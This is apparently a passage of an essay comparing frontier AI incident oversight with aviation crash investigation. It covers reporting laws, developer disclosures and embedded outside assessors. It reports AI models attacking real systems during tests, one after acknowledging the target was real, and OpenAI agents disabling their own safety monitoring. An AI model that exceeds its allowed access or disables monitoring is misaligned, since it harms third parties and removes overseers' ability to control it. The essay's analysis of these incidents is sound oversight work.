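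Some of the harms that worry researchers have no precedent. Missile engineers could not wait for accidents either, but they knew what an exploding missile would do. Engineers often calculate risk as probability times severity, and Feakins and colleagues observe that under this formula even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to produce an infinite risk. They suggest the British rule of reducing risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, but applying that rule still requires some estimate of the harm.

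Finally, nobody has agreed how much evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent of the flight software standard DO-178C or the car standard ISO 26262. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have defined levels of dangerous capability that look a little like assurance levels, but each company wrote its own, whereas manufacturers of flight software follow a shared standard.

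### The incidents of 2026

Frontier AI has begun to accumulate a record of failures. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations and later searched far more widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases it found came from tests built by the same partner, and that Anthropic notified everyone affected.

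The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, so the faulty connection seems to explain much of what happened, but not all of it. When Anthropic edited the record of one case to make it clearer that the target was real, the model still attacked it while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. Correcting only the connection would therefore have left part of the problem in place, as correcting only two lines of code would have done in the Therac-25.

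Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to their assigned exercises and did not hide what they did. It published the record for others to study. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company also describes a new automatic check that blocks suspicious actions during tests, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. OpenAI later disclosed unexpected activity on US government websites (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*) and agents that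 weakened the company's own safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. It rated two of the latest four "critical", but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company took months to discover or disclose them.

These counts do not provide a failure rate, because they depend on how hard each company searched and what it chose to call an incident. Dividing Anthropic's four cases by 481 million transcripts would be especially misleading, since the four shared a cause and there could have been many more if the partner had run more tests.

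The reports are more useful as descriptions of how things go wrong, and they are more candid than AECL was about the Therac-25. But in each case, the company that built the model also investigated the failure, judged how serious it was and decided what to tell the public.

### Fifteen days and 72 hours

Some governments now require AI developers to report incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, summarises the American rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

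Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of the companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and include a root cause analysis. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company detects, investigates and reports critical incidents.

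A reporting deadline helps only after somebody has noticed the incident, so a 72-hour limit would have done little to shorten the months that OpenAI took to find its critical cases. New York also requires reports only of critical incidents, whereas US operators of self-driving cars had to report even trivial contacts. Developers can learn the same lessons from near misses with less harm, so a high reporting threshold could leave much of the useful experience inside the companies. Other developers also learn nothing from a report to a state authority unless the authority passes on what it learns.

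### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors could find problems that a company misses or plays down. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. METR publishes its own conclusions, although Anthropic can remove confidential details.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that an assessor can disagree in public. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

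In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the company wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could share its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers could not check the reasoning. A crash investigator who had to withhold most of the flight data would likewise have trouble convincing other manufacturers to change their designs.

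Even so, this was an improvement. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which private information METR could reveal.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and delays to publication. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models. It secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

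Critics say OpenAI's pilot gives outside researchers less access than the company promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered them "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

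A more basic objection is that the companies can end these arrangements. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify some of these staff. However, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, whereas the engineers who check flight software for the FAA are usually paid by the manufacturer. But the FAA can refuse to certify the aircraft, and METR has no regulator with comparable power behind it.

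Aviation investigations changed later designs because outsiders carried them out, the findings became public, and somebody had to act on them. Each of the new arrangements for frontier AI meets some of these conditions.

| Arrangement | Who investigates | What the public learns | Who acts on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company disclosures | The developer | What the developer chooses to publish | The developer |
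| State reporting laws | Mainly the developer | Depends on what the authority releases | The developer, with fines if it breaks the reporting rules |
| Embedded assessors | An outside organisation, with access the developer grants | Conclusions, with redactions and possible delays | The developer |
| Airliner crash investigations | A public body | A detailed report | Regulators, who can ground the aircraft |

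### Where the two sides part

Few people on either side think today's safety cases are good enough. One disagreement is about whether anyone can judge a model apart from its uses. Sceptics would find it difficult to dismiss an example in which a developer published a safety case for its model and a hospital, say, built on that case to satisfy its own regulator. Supporters would have to reconsider if serious incidents kept coming from uses or abilities that no safety case had mentioned.

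They also differ on how far to trust tests. Apollo Research will see how models behave both under evaluation and in use inside OpenAI, so it may be able to compare the two. If the behavior matched closely over several generations of models, that would strengthen every argument that ultimately relies on a test score. A wide gap would undermine the cyber template at its lowest step, however carefully its developers had built the rest.

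Supporters expect developers to learn enough from small failures to prevent large ones. Sceptics fear that the models will change too quickly for this to work, or that the first failure of a new kind will be too large. The incident reports can be used to test the supporters' view. If another developer's models reach real systems through a badly isolated test environment in 2027, that developer will not have learned from Anthropic's tests. The fly-fix-fly routine will have begun to work for frontier AI if such incidents disappear across the industry while outsiders are still looking for them.

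The remaining dispute is about who decides whether the evidence is sufficient. An agreed standard would settle part of it, especially if independent teams applied it to the same model and reached the same verdict. A developer that delayed a release because an outside assessor objected would show that the current voluntary arrangements can work. If a developer overruled such an objection and nobody could stop the release, sceptics would have good reason to say that frontier AI had adopted aviation's documentation but not its authority to ground aircraft.
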